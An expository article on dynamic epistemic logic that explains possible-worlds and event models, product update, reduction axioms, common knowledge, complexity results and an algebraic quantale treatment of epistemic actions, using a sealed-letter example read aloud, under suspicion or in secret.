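# Epistemic actions in algebra and sequent calculus: reasoning about knowledge change under secrecy, lies and incomplete information

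## What has to be modelled when knowledge changes?

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It describes what agents, meaning any parties that can hold information (people, card players, computer processes), know about the world and about each other. Dynamic epistemic logic adds epistemic actions, which are events such as an announcement, a private message or a lie that change what agents know or believe without changing the other facts. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2018), in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, illustrate the limits of this definition with a coin under a cup. When Anne lifts the cup and looks, only information changes, but when she flips the coin, a fact about the coin changes as well, so the event is no longer purely epistemic.

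### One letter, three readings

A sealed letter states whether some statement p is true. Suppose that p is true, but neither Anne nor Bob knows this, and each knows that the other does not know. Logicians have used many versions of this story. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi (2026), in *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, use one in which Bob cannot tell whether Anne has opened the letter, and *Epistemic Learning Programs A Calculus for Describing Epistemic Action Models* (2013) sets several others in a bar.

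Anne might read the letter aloud. Then both know p, Bob knows that Anne knows it, Anne knows that he knows that, and so on without end. Logicians call this common knowledge.

Or Bob might go to the bar to order a drink, leaving Anne alone with the letter. She reads it, and when he returns he cannot tell whether she has. Bob's information is now incomplete, since he knows neither whether p is true nor whether Anne knows. He believes nothing false, but an epistemic action can make an agent lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Before he went to the bar, Bob knew that Anne did not know p, and now he is unsure.

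In the secret reading, Bob goes to the bar suspecting nothing. Anne reads the letter and seals it again. Bob's state of mind has not changed, but his belief that she does not know whether p is true was correct before she read the letter and is now false.

Anne learns p in every version, but her action looks different to Bob, so a theory of epistemic actions has to represent each event together with how it appears to each agent. The agent who learns something can also be the one deceived. In one of the bar stories, Anne thinks she is reading alone while her companion spies on her through the window, so she ends up with a false belief.

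Some announcements become false once they are heard, so it is not enough to keep a list of known facts for each agent and add to it as news arrives. If Anne tells Bob "p is true and you don't know it", her statement is true when she makes it and false once he has heard it. Plaza (1989), in *Logics of public communications*, works through a similar case, in which the message is that one agent knows that another does not know whether p. This message is true before the announcement and false afterwards.

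### Possible worlds

The standard way to make all this exact goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in the 1960s. An agent who lacks information considers several situations possible, and knows whatever is true in all of them. A possible-worlds model (also called a Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke) consists of a set of worlds, a specification of which basic facts hold in each world, and for each agent a relation that links every world to the worlds the agent considers possible from there. Write □_A m for "Anne knows m", or "Anne believes m" where she could be mistaken. The definition is then:

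□_A m is true at a world w exactly when m is true at every world that Anne considers possible from w.

Before anyone touches the letter, the model needs only two worlds: the actual world w, where p is true, and v, where p is false. From either world, both agents consider both worlds possible, so □_A p and □_B p are false at w. After Anne reads the letter aloud, only w remains, and both formulas are true there.

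The suspected reading needs four worlds, because for each answer to the question there is one world in which Anne has read the letter and one in which she has not. Bob cannot tell any of the four apart. If Anne has read the letter, she considers only the world she is in possible. If she has not, she cannot tell the two unread worlds apart. Two worlds can agree on p and differ only in what Anne knows, so a world is more than a list of basic facts. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi arrive at the same four worlds for their version, which differs only in that the actual world is one where Anne has left the letter closed.

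The model of the secret reading keeps the old worlds w and v and adds a new actual world u, in which p is true and Anne has read the letter. At u, Anne considers only u possible, while Bob considers only w and v possible. Anne therefore knows p at u, but Bob believes that she does not. His belief can be false because the actual world is not among those he considers possible.

□_A m is itself true or false at each world, so it can go inside another □, and the same definition covers knowledge about knowledge. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly these layers build up. Ann e-mails Bob the date of a dinner, and he reads the message. Bob now knows the date and knows that Ann knows it, but Ann does not know that Bob knows, since he may not have opened the message. Bob replies, and Ann reads the reply. She now knows that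 he knows, but Bob cannot assume that she has read his reply. Each further message adds one layer and leaves the next one missing, whereas a telephone call supplies all of them at once.

Under this definition, every agent knows every logical truth, however complicated, because a logical truth holds in every world. She also knows all the logical consequences of whatever else she knows. Plaza accepts this and calls such agents logically omniscient. The theory describes ideal reasoners, so its conclusions apply to people only to the extent that they reason well.

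### Knowledge and belief

Whether □_A stands for knowledge or belief depends on which conditions Anne's relation satisfies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) explains the usual conditions in plain terms. Logicians combine these into two standard systems, S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief.

| Condition on Anne's relation | Principle | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|
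| Reflexive: from every world, she considers that world itself possible | If □_A m, then m | yes | no |
| Serial: from every world, she considers some world possible | Never both □_A m and □_A ¬m | yes | yes |
| Transitive: whatever is possible from a possible world is possible | If □_A m, then □_A □_A m | yes | yes |
| Euclidean: any two worlds she considers possible are possible from each other | If not □_A m, then □_A ¬□_A m | yes | yes |

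In an S5 model, the relation groups together the worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. The actual world is always among those the agent considers possible, so what the agent knows is true. The reading aloud and the suspected reading both yield S5 models. The secret reading does not, because Bob's relation at u leaves out u. Its model still satisfies the other three conditions, so it fits KD45. As *Lattice Theory in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) points out, KD45 lacks the truth principle because believing something does not make it true.

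Some philosophers reject S5 even for knowledge. They object in particular to the last row of the table, because someone who is wrongly sure of m does not know m, and does not know that she does not know it. Formal systems can also assume less than KD45. The algebra of Alexandru Baltag, Bob Coecke and Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh imposes none of the four conditions in general, and □_A represents knowledge only where wrong beliefs cannot arise.

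### Order, joins and adjoint maps

That algebra replaces worlds with an order. In a model with worlds, a proposition can be identified with the set of worlds where it is true. In the secret-reading model, p is the set {u, w}, and "Anne does not know whether p" is the set {w, v}. One proposition entails another exactly when its set is contained in the other's. In *Epistemic actions as resources*, Baltag, Coecke and Sadrzadeh drop the worlds but keep this order, writing m ≤ m′ when m entails m′. Smaller elements carry more information. The smallest is ⊥, the impossible proposition, and the largest is ⊤, which is always true.

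The join of two elements, m ∨ m′, is their least upper bound, meaning that it lies above both and below every other element that does. For sets of worlds the join is the union, and for propositions it means "or". Actions also have joins. If q is the action in which Anne reads the letter and q′ the one in which she leaves it closed, then q ∨ q′ is the unresolved choice between them. Bob has to allow for both when he returns from the bar. A complete lattice is an order in which every collection of elements has a join.

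An adjoint is a kind of partner for a map between orders. The map g is the (right) adjoint of f when, for all a and b,

f(a) ≤ b exactly when a ≤ g(b).

On the whole numbers, if f doubles its input, then g halves its input and rounds down. For example, 2a ≤ 7 holds exactly when a ≤ 3, and g(7) = 3. In general, g(b) is the largest a for which f(a) ≤ b. A map between complete lattices has such a partner exactly when it preserves all joins, meaning that applying the map to a join gives the same result as applying it to each element and then joining the results.

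Belief is an adjoint of appearance. Bob's appearance map f_B sends a set of worlds to the set of all worlds that Bob considers possible from at least one world in it. In the secret-reading model, f_B({u}) = {w, v}, so when the real situation is u, Bob thinks it is w or v. The proposition that Anne does not know whether p is also {w, v}. So f_B({u}) ≤ {w, v}, and by the adjoint condition {u} ≤ □_B{w, v}, which means that at u Bob believes Anne does not know whether p. He does not believe p at u, because {w, v} is not contained in p, which is {u, w}.

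Either map determines the other, so how situations look to an agent fixes what the agent believes. Several laws of belief then follow without separate axioms. For instance, belief is a right adjoint, and right adjoints always preserve greatest lower bounds. The greatest lower bound of two propositions is their "and", so Bob believes "m and m′" exactly when he believes m and believes m′.

### Sequents and the cut rule

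A sequent is an expression Γ ⊢ m, read "m follows from Γ", where the context Γ is a list of assumptions. In ordinary logic it is correct when the assumptions, joined by "and", entail m. A sequent calculus is a set of rules for deriving sequents from other sequents, starting from trivial ones such as m ⊢ m. A typical rule derives Γ ⊢ m ∧ m′ from Γ ⊢ m and Γ ⊢ m′, where ∧ is "and". Baltag, Coecke and Sadrzadeh also allow actions and agents in contexts, so a conclusion may hold in the world as it appears to Bob but fail in the real one.

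A calculus is sound when everything derivable in it is valid in the intended models, and complete when everything valid in those models is derivable. Both properties depend on which models are intended, so calling a calculus "sound and complete" is not very informative without stating the class of models. For example, the sequent □_A m ⊢ m is valid in all S5 models, but the corresponding sequent for Bob, □_B m ⊢ m, fails in the secret-reading model because Bob believes something false there. A calculus that cannot derive □_A m ⊢ m may therefore be complete for possible-worlds models in general but incomplete for S5 models.

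The cut rule formalises the use of a lemma: from Γ ⊢ m and m, Δ ⊢ m′, derive Γ, Δ ⊢ m′. The intermediate formula m disappears from the result. With a single assumption on each side, the rule says that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c then a ≤ c, so its correctness is not in doubt. But it makes proof search difficult, because someone working backwards from Γ, Δ ⊢ m′ has to guess m from infinitely many candidates. Proof theorists therefore try to show cut elimination, meaning that anything provable with cut is provable without it. In a typical cut-free calculus, every formula in a proof is part of some formula in its conclusion, which greatly narrows the search. Cut elimination is still an active research topic in this field, and Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi count the dispensability of cut among the main results of their 2026 calculus.

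### From announcements to algebra

Plaza published the first logic of announcements in 1989, in the poster proceedings of a symposium on intelligent systems. He extended S5 with an operation for honest public statements. After such a statement, all agents discard the worlds where it is false. He proved this logic sound and complete. He left messages to a single listener for other work, although one of his own puzzles contains two. Van Ditmarsch (2007) remarks in *Comments to 'logics of public communications'* that almost every paper in the field cites Plaza's and that he himself had never seen the original proceedings.

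In *Reasoning about Information Change* (1997), Gerbrandy and Groeneveld independently approached the problem from the semantics of natural language. Their logic covers untruthful announcements and announcements made only to some agents while the others do not suspect that anyone has learned anything, as in the secret reading of the letter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, agents in this logic may stop considering the actual world possible, so it is better described as a logic of belief than of knowledge.

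Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1998), in *The Logic of Public Announcements and Common Knowledge and Private Suspicions*, supplied the general theory. They gave an event the same kind of structure as a situation, with several possible events and, for each agent, a relation between them. Combining this event model with a possible-worlds model yields the model after the event. The theory handles the suspected reading, in which an outsider knows that something may have happened, as easily as the secret one. The 1999 report version contains a sound and complete system that also covers common knowledge. The approach became so dominant that many authors use "dynamic epistemic logic" to mean this theory.

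Some logicians were uneasy with the 1998 theory because its formulas contain whole event models as symbols. Between 2004 and 2007, Baltag, Coecke and Sadrzadeh pursued an algebraic alternative. The existing theory defined both updating a situation and performing one action after another as constructions on particular models, but they wanted these to be basic operations obeying stated laws. They used the quantale, an ordered structure with a well-behaved composition operation that mathematicians had already applied to concurrent processes and quantum logic, and let its elements be the epistemic actions. According to *Epistemic actions as resources*, the result subsumes "the crucial fragment" of the 1998 theory without assuming that every proposition has a negation.

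## How do possible-worlds models represent announcements and private actions?

Plaza's logic represents a public announcement by deleting the worlds where the announced statement is false. Deletion is not enough to represent private actions. After the secret reading of the letter, Bob must still consider possible a world that Anne has ruled out, and after the suspected reading, the model has more worlds than before. The event models of Baltag, Moss and Solecki can represent all three readings.

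### Event models and product update

An event model consists of:

- a finite, non-empty set of events;
- for each event e, a precondition pre(e), which is a formula that must be true for e to be able to happen;
- for each agent, a relation that links every event to the events the agent considers possible while it is happening.

An epistemic action q is an event model together with the event in it that actually happens, and pre(q) is the precondition of that event. Agents learn from an event through its precondition. For example, the event in which Anne opens the letter and reads "p" can happen only where p is true, so anyone who knows that it happened can conclude that p was true.

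The product update combines a possible-worlds model with an event model as follows:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) of an old world w and an event e such that pre(e) is true at w.
- An agent links (w, e) to (v, e′) exactly when the agent links w to v and also links e to e′.
- A basic fact is true at (w, e) exactly when it is true at w.

If w is the actual world and e the actual event, then (w, e) is the new actual world. The formula [q]m, "after q, m", is true at w when either pre(q) is false at w, meaning q cannot happen there, or m is true at (w, e) in the new model.

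Agents in this theory do not forget. An agent must link both components to confuse two outcomes, so she never confuses them if she could already tell the old worlds apart or could tell the events apart.

An event model describes only what the agents know about the event, while the possible-worlds model describes what they know about the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a card game in which Ann and Bob each hold a red or a white card, and Bob leaves his face down while he is out of the room. The event model for "Ann may have looked" has three events that Bob cannot tell apart: Ann sees red, she sees white, or she does not look. If Bob knows that his card is red, the product update rules out for him the event in which she sees white, because that event cannot happen in any world he considers possible. The same event model also gives the right result in other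 starting situations.

### The letter story, computed

The starting model again has the actual world w, where p is true, and v, where p is false. Each version of the story needs its own event model. In all three, Anne knows which event is happening, so she links every event only to itself.

| Version | Event | Precondition | Events Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud | *aloud* | p | *aloud* |
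| Suspected | *reads p* | p | all three |
| | *reads not-p* | ¬p | all three |
| | *leaves closed* | ⊤ | all three |
| Secret | *reads* | p | *nothing* |
| | *nothing* | ⊤ | *nothing* |

When the event is reading aloud, the possible pairs are (w, *aloud*) and (v, *aloud*). The second is removed because p is false at v, leaving only (w, *aloud*). Both agents link this world to itself, so both know p and each knows that the other knows it. Any event model with a single event that every agent links to itself works this way, so public announcements are a special case of the general theory.

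In the suspected case, two worlds and three events make six pairs. Anne cannot read "p" at v or "not p" at w, so four remain as worlds of the new model. Bob links all four to one another because he links both original worlds and all three events. Anne links (w, *leaves closed*) and (v, *leaves closed*) to each other because she could not tell w from v and has learned nothing since. She links each of the other two worlds only to itself. These are the four worlds the story seemed to require, and Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi compute them from the same three events.

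**Secret.** Of the four pairs, only (v, *reads*) drops out, which leaves three worlds. The actual one is (w, *reads*). Anne links it only to itself, so she knows p. Bob links w to both w and v, and he links *reads* only to *nothing*, so at the actual world he considers (w, *nothing*) and (v, *nothing*) possible. These exclude the actual world, so his relation is no longer reflexive, and he falsely believes that Anne does not know whether p is true.

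The loss of reflexivity comes entirely from the event model. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if an agent's relations in the original model and the event model are both reflexive, so is the relation in the product, and the same holds for transitivity and the Euclidean condition. Updating an S5 model with an S5 event model therefore yields an S5 model, as in the suspected reading. In the secret reading, Bob's relation between events is not reflexive, because he does not consider the actual event possible. The product relation can fail to be serial even when both original relations are serial, and at a world where seriality fails, the agent believes everything, including contradictions.

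Product update can also create worlds that cannot be reached from the actual world along the agents' links, and these worlds do not affect the truth of any formula at the actual world. Suppose Anne does nothing while Bob is out, but we use the event model for the secret reading with *nothing* as the actual event. The update still creates (w, *reads*), although neither agent considers it possible, nor considers it possible that the other does, and so on. *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs* (Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale, 2026) therefore defines a "pointed update" that keeps only the reachable pairs. This matters when many actions follow one another, because every product update can multiply the number of worlds.

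Two successive actions q and q′ can also be combined into one action, q•q′. Each of its events pairs an event from the first model with one from the second, and an agent links two pairs when she links their first components and their second components. The pair (e, e′) can happen when e can happen and e′ can happen after it, so its precondition is pre(e) ∧ [q]pre(e′), where q is the first event model with e as its actual event. Doing q and then q′ has the same effect as doing q•q′, so [q][q′]m and [q•q′]m are always equivalent.

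### Rewriting actions away

The reduction axioms are equivalences that move [q] inward through a formula until it disappears:

- **Facts:** [q]p ↔ (pre(q) → p), where p is a basic fact.
- **Negation:** [q]¬m ↔ (pre(q) → ¬[q]m).
- **Conjunction:** [q](m ∧ m′) ↔ ([q]m ∧ [q]m′).
- **Knowledge:** [q]□_A m ↔ (pre(q) → (□_A[q₁]m ∧ … ∧ □_A[qₖ]m)).

In the knowledge axiom, q₁, …, qₖ are the actions that Anne considers possible when q happens. They share q's event model but have different actual events. The axiom means that Anne will believe m after q exactly when, if q can happen, she already believes, for each of these actions, that m would be true after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who watches a friend become elated during a private phone call. She does not know what he is hearing, but in every possibility she considers he is getting good news, so she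 knows the news is good.

The axiom also explains why the secret reading doesn't affect Bob. Let q be the reading and q₀ the action in which nothing happens, the only action Bob considers possible. Then [q]□_B m is equivalent to p → □_B[q₀]m. Since q₀ changes nothing, this is equivalent to p → □_B m. So if Anne can read "p" in the letter, Bob believes afterwards exactly what he believed before.

Now take the statement that after the secret reading both agents believe p, and rewrite it by hand:

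[q](□_A p ∧ □_B p)

↔ [q]□_A p ∧ [q]□_B p (conjunction)

↔ (p → □_A[q]p) ∧ (p → □_B[q₀]p) (knowledge, for each agent)

↔ (p → □_A(p → p)) ∧ (p → □_B(⊤ → p)) (facts, for each action)

The formula p → p is a logical truth, so Anne always believes it and the left half is true everywhere. In the right half, ⊤ → p is equivalent to p, so the whole formula reduces to p → □_B p, which contains no action. If p is true, both agents will believe p after the secret reading exactly when Bob believes it beforehand, which he does not in the letter story.

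The same method shows what happens when Anne tells Bob "p is true and you don't know it". Let m be p ∧ ¬□_B p, and let m! be its public announcement, whose precondition is m. By the knowledge axiom, [m!]□_B p is equivalent to m → □_B[m!]p, which the axiom for facts turns into m → □_B(m → p). Since p is a conjunct of m, m → p is a logical truth, so [m!]□_B p is always true. The negation axiom then turns [m!]¬□_B p into m → ¬[m!]□_B p, which is equivalent to ¬m. So [m!]m is also equivalent to ¬m, which means that it holds only vacuously, when m is false and Anne could not truthfully have announced it.

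Each axiom leaves the action applied to a simpler formula, so the rewriting always ends. When one action occurs inside another, we can rewrite the inner one first or merge the two with the equivalence for q•q′, which Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi include among their axioms. To prove completeness, suppose that m is valid. The axioms prove m equivalent to some formula m° without actions. Because the axioms are sound, m° is also valid. Ordinary epistemic logic is complete, so it proves m°, and the equivalence then gives a proof of m.

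The argument works for any underlying logic whose class of models is closed under the updates. It covers S5 if the event models are also S5 models. For KD45 we have to restrict the actions, because an update could otherwise destroy seriality. Completeness here is a property of a list of axioms, which is little help in finding a proof. Sequent calculi for the same logic are a separate line of work.

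### Common knowledge

The argument so far leaves out common knowledge. A formula m is common knowledge, written C m, at a world w when m is true at every world reachable from w in finitely many links, whichever agents the links belong to. The number of links can be zero, so m must be true at w itself. If E m means "every agent knows m", then C m is equivalent to the infinite conjunction of m, E m, E E m and so on.

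Two axioms describe C in a model that does not change. The Mix axiom is C m ↔ (m ∧ E C m). The Induction axiom is C(m → E m) → (m → C m), so if m is true, and it is common knowledge that everyone knows m whenever m is true, then m is common knowledge.

We would also need a reduction axiom for [q]C m, but there is none even for public announcements. Consider three worlds in a row. At w both p and another fact r are true, at x p is false, and at y p is true but r is false. Anne cannot tell w from x, and Bob cannot tell x from y. If someone announces p, then x disappears and y is cut off from w, so r becomes common knowledge at w. Before the announcement, C(p → r) is false at w because y is reachable through x, so this natural candidate for a reduction of [p!]C r fails. [p!]C r requires r to be true at every world reachable from w along a path on which p is true throughout, and C cannot restrict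 paths in this way. □ cannot either, since a formula with n nested boxes depends only on worlds at most n links away.

That argument rules out one candidate. *Logics for Epistemic Actions* (2022) proves that adding public announcements to epistemic logic with common knowledge makes it strictly more expressive, so no candidate can work in general. The proof uses a game in which one player tries to expose a difference between two models within n moves and the other tries to hide it. If the second player can always succeed, no formula with at most n nested □ and C operators distinguishes the models.

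Logicians have dealt with this in two ways. One is to keep the language and add a rule of inference. To prove that m will be common knowledge after the announcement of p, find a formula h for which you can prove

h → [p!]m and (h ∧ p) → E h.

From these premises we can infer h → [p!]C m. The formula h is an invariant. If it is true at a world that survives the announcement, it is true at every surviving world linked to that one, and so at every world along a chain of such links. Wherever h is true, m holds after the announcement. For the letter read aloud, we can take ⊤ for h and p for m. Both premises are then trivial, and the conclusion is that p becomes common knowledge. In harder cases we have to find a suitable h, much as we have to find a lemma when using the cut rule. With this rule and the two axioms for C, Baltag, Moss and Solecki proved completeness without translating the dynamic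 language into the static one.

The alternative is to make the static language richer, as van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi did in 2006 with relativised common knowledge. The formula C(m | m′) is true at w when m is true at the end of every path from w that stays within worlds where m′ is true. With this operator, [p!]C r is equivalent to p → C(r | p), and the rewriting works again. In the three-world example, the only path from w that stays within the p-worlds is the one that never leaves w, so C(r | p) is true there, as it should be.

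Relativised common knowledge still differs from common knowledge after an announcement. In the letter story, before Anne reads the letter aloud, C(□_A p | p) is false at w because Anne does not yet know p, but [p!]C □_A p is true. The relativised operator restricts the paths but evaluates the formula at their ends in the old model, so the rewriting has to continue inside the operator.

Neither method helps once the language can express repeating announcements any number of times. Miller and Moss showed in 2005 that no recursive list of axioms captures the valid formulas of such a language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

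### What the translation costs

Without common knowledge, then, actions add no expressive power, because every formula has an equivalent without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* draws this conclusion for public announcements. But the equivalent formula can be much longer. In the suspected reading, Bob considers three events possible, so the knowledge axiom turns [q]□_B m into a formula with three copies of m. Each further □_B triples the number of copies, so [q]□_B□_B m leads to nine.

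Some of this growth is unavoidable. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call one language exponentially more succinct than another if it can express everything the other can without longer formulas, and if it contains a sequence of formulas whose length grows at most linearly while their shortest equivalents in the other language grow exponentially. Lutz (2006), in *Complexity and Succinctness of Public Announcement Logic*, proved that public announcement logic can express some properties exponentially more succinctly than epistemic logic, but left the case of S5 models open. That case is harder because formulas that are not equivalent in general may be equivalent on S5 models, so a proof must rule out more short formulas. French, van der Hoek, Iliev and Kooi (2011) settled it for more than three agents, using games in which the length of play corresponds to the size of a formula.

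Long formulas do not necessarily make reasoning slow. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a formula is true at some world of some model, and m is valid exactly when ¬m is not satisfiable. Model checking is the problem of deciding whether a formula is true at a given world of a given model. The table uses the standard complexity classes. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, and PSPACE those solvable with polynomial memory. EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME allow exponential and doubly exponential time, and NEXPTIME allows exponential time for an algorithm that always guesses correctly. A problem is complete for a class when it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

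| Language | Satisfiability | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic logic | PSPACE-complete | in P |
| with public announcements | PSPACE-complete | in P |
| with event models | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Epistemic logic with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete | in P |
| with public announcements | EXPTIME-complete | in P |
| with event models | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

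Public announcements thus add no complexity in this sense, as Lutz showed, even though rewriting a formula to remove them can make it exponentially longer. *Public announcements, public assignments and the complexity of their logic* (van Ditmarsch, Herzig and de Lima, 2012) gives a translation into epistemic logic that avoids this growth. It uses new propositional letters to abbreviate subformulas, so that a subformula that would otherwise be repeated is written out only once. This is consistent with the succinctness results because the translated formula contains extra letters, so it is not an equivalent formula in the original vocabulary.

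General event models make reasoning harder. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, point out that deciding satisfiability by rewriting would take exponential memory. They improve on this with a tableau method, which searches systematically for a model without using the reduction axioms. Each entry records a world, a sequence of events and a formula true at that world after those events. The search takes at most nondeterministic exponential time. To show that no essentially faster method exists, they encode the problem of tiling an exponentially large grid. Their hardness proof requires a language that can express an unresolved choice between actions, which the algebra represents as a join.

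Model checking can be done by computing every product update and looking up the answer, but the models can grow exponentially. Aucher and Schwarzentruber's algorithm avoids building them by keeping only the original world and the list of events so far. It recomputes preconditions whenever it needs them, which takes time but little memory. Their proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard starts from Boolean formulas of the form "for every value of p₁ there is a value of p₂ such that…". Choosing a truth value for a variable pᵢ is represented by choosing between two actions, one that attaches a chain of length i to the actual world to represent "pᵢ is true" and one that changes nothing. The construction needs just one agent, and every precondition is ⊤.

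Chains of this kind are not S5 models. For S5 models, De Haan and van de Pol (2018) show that model checking takes polynomial time when there is a single agent, each model has one designated world or event, and events do not change facts. They also note an earlier result that the problem is PSPACE-hard for S5 models with two agents if the language has further features, such as several possible actual events.

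Charrier and Schwarzentruber (2018), in *Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Common Knowledge*, supplied the last row of the table, and their results hold for S5 models too. Model checking stays in PSPACE because an algorithm can test for a long chain of links between two worlds by guessing a world in the middle and testing each half separately, so the memory it needs grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Model checking and satisfiability also keep the same complexity when the input describes models more compactly, using formulas and short programs. For example, if each of n children may or may not have a muddy forehead, an explicit model has 2ⁿ worlds, but the compact description has a size polynomial in n. The lower bound for satisfiability relies on events that change basic facts, and Charrier and Schwarzentruber left open whether the problem is equally hard when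 every event is purely epistemic.

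## What is an epistemic system, and how does it turn update into algebra?

Baltag and colleagues treat update as an operation inside a single fixed structure, which they call an epistemic system. This system consists of a lattice M of propositions, a quantale Q of actions that operate on M, and two appearance maps for each agent, one on M and one on Q.

### Propositions, actions and update

M is a complete lattice ordered by entailment. It may lack negation, and conjunction need not distribute over disjunction. An element can describe one feature of a situation, such as p, or a whole situation. In the letter story, the two starting worlds w and v become elements of M, with w ≤ p. The element w ∨ v leaves open which of the two worlds is real.

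Q is also a complete lattice, and here q ≤ q′ means that q is one way for q′ to happen. The composition q•q′ means doing q and then q′. It is associative, its unit 1 is the action in which nothing happens, and it distributes over joins on both sides:

(q ∨ q′)•r = (q•r) ∨ (q′•r) and r•(q ∨ q′) = (r•q) ∨ (r•q′).

The same holds for joins of any number of actions. These laws define a quantale. They do not include q•q = q or q•q′ = q′•q, and epistemic actions violate both. Once Anne has announced "p is true and you don't know it", Bob knows p, so she cannot truthfully make the same announcement again. She can then announce that p is true, but she cannot truthfully make these two announcements in the opposite order. Baltag and colleagues describe actions as resources because quantales had already served as models of linear logic, in which a proof may use each assumption only once.

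The update m·q is the strongest proposition that holds after q happens in situation m. It has to satisfy these laws:

- (m ∨ m′)·q = (m·q) ∨ (m′·q) and m·(q ∨ q′) = (m·q) ∨ (m·q′), again for joins of any number of elements;
- m·1 = m;
- m·(q•q′) = (m·q)·q′.

*Actions and Resources in Epistemic Logic* (Sadrzadeh, 2006) gives an example without agents, based on the possible states of a computer. M contains all sets of states, and Q contains all relations between states, each of which represents a program that may lead from one state to several others. Then m·q is the set of states that program q can reach from the states in m, q•q′ runs one program after the other, and q ∨ q′ runs either program.

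The first law also covers the join of no elements, which is ⊥, so ⊥·q = ⊥ and m·⊥ = ⊥. This means that an impossible situation stays impossible after any action, and an impossible action has no possible outcome. If m·q = ⊥, then q cannot happen in m. For instance, if q is the action in which Anne opens the letter and reads "p", then v·q = ⊥.

Since m·q is also an element of M, the lattice M must contain the situations at every stage of the story. M can therefore be very large, though a calculation uses only a few of its elements.

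### How situations and actions look to an agent

The element f_A(m) of M is how situation m appears to Anne. If f_A(m) = m, she has complete information about m, and if f_A(m) = ⊤, she has none. Before anyone touches the letter, the situation appears to both agents as w ∨ v, whether it is really w or v.

The element f_A(q) of Q is how action q looks to agent A. Let q again be the action in which Anne reads "p". If she reads it aloud, f_B(q) = q. If she reads it in secret, f_B(q) = 1, because Bob thinks nothing is happening. If he suspects she may have read it, f_B(q) is the join of q and the other actions he considers possible. Mathematicians who had studied such pairs of M and Q used maps that leave actions unchanged, so that f(m·q) = f(m)·q. With such maps, every agent would see every action as it is, so no action could be secret.

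Both maps must preserve joins. If the situation is either m or m′, then it looks to Anne either the way m looks or the way m′ looks. The maps must also satisfy three inequalities:

- **Unit:** 1 ≤ f_A(1)
- **Composition:** f_A(q•q′) ≤ f_A(q)•f_A(q′)
- **Update:** f_A(m·q) ≤ f_A(m)·f_A(q)

The unit inequality means that when nothing happens, Anne must consider it possible that nothing is happening. Baltag and colleagues regard this as a minimal requirement of rationality. She may also suspect that a hidden action r is taking place, in which case f_A(1) = 1 ∨ r. Requiring f_A(1) = 1 would rule out such suspicions.

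Because m·1 = m, Bob's view of the situation after the action 1 is f_B(m), the same as before, whatever f_B(1) is. If Anne leaves the letter closed and Bob comes back wondering whether she has read it, his view has changed, so the action cannot have been 1. We have to represent it by a separate action e that can happen in any situation and changes no facts, with f_B(e) equal to the join of e and the two possible readings of the letter.

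Suspicion is also one reason the composition law is an inequality. Since q•1 = q, equality would require f_A(q) = f_A(q)•f_A(1), which can fail when f_A(1) contains more than 1. Sadrzadeh gives another reason, using a tossed coin that a referee has covered with his hand. Suppose the referee truthfully announces that the coin shows tails, then secretly looks and sees heads. This sequence cannot happen, so it equals ⊥, and so does its appearance. But the players do not notice the second action, so combining the appearances of the two actions gives just the announcement, which is possible.

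The update inequality is the main law of the theory. It means that an agent updates her view of the situation with her view of the action. When Anne reads "p" in the letter, the right-hand side is

f_A(w)·f_A(q) = (w ∨ v)·q = (w·q) ∨ (v·q) = (w·q) ∨ ⊥ = w·q.

She started with two options, and the action eliminated the one in which it was impossible. Agents learn this way in an epistemic system, and the calculation uses only the law that update preserves joins.

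Equality can fail because the real situation may rule out an action that is possible in the situation as it looks to the agent. If the letter contains "not p", then v·q = ⊥, so f_B(v·q) = ⊥. But if Bob suspects nothing, then f_B(v)·f_B(q) = (w ∨ v)·1 = w ∨ v. When m or q is a join of several alternatives, only some of them may be ruled out. Those disappear from the left-hand side while their appearances remain on the right. *Algebra and sequent calculus for epistemic actions* (Baltag, Coecke and Sadrzadeh, 2004) interprets the inequality itself as an expression of learning, but Anne also learns in cases where the two sides are equal.

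That earlier paper also identifies a case in which equality holds in all possible-worlds models. It calls a pair (m, q) coherent when no possible part of m rules out any possible part of q, that is, when m′ ≤ m, q′ ≤ q and m′·q′ = ⊥ together imply that m′ or q′ is ⊥. It calls a system "strong" if the update inequality is an equality for every coherent pair. The 2004 definition also required equality in the other two laws, as in event models, where agents compare sequences of events component by component. The 2007 definition relaxed both laws to allow for suspicion, and it does not require systems to be strong.

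### Deriving belief and "after"

Belief is again the right adjoint of appearance, so f_A(m) ≤ m′ exactly when m ≤ □_A m′. Updating with a fixed action q also preserves joins, so it has a right adjoint too, written [q]:

m·q ≤ m′ exactly when m ≤ [q]m′.

So [q]m′ is the weakest proposition that guarantees m′ after q. In *Dynamic Epistemic Algebra*, Panangaden and Sadrzadeh (2010) identify it with the weakest precondition of Hoare logic, a system for proving that computer programs are correct.

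The laws of [q] follow from the laws of update. For example, the following statements are equivalent for any n:

n ≤ [q•q′]m

n·(q•q′) ≤ m

(n·q)·q′ ≤ m

n·q ≤ [q′]m

n ≤ [q][q′]m

Since this holds for every n, [q•q′]m = [q][q′]m. In the possible-worlds theory, we had to prove this equivalence from how products of event models are constructed. We can show similarly that [1]m = m, that [q] preserves "and", and that [q ∨ q′]m = [q]m ∧ [q′]m. The last equation means that a choice between actions guarantees m exactly when both actions do.

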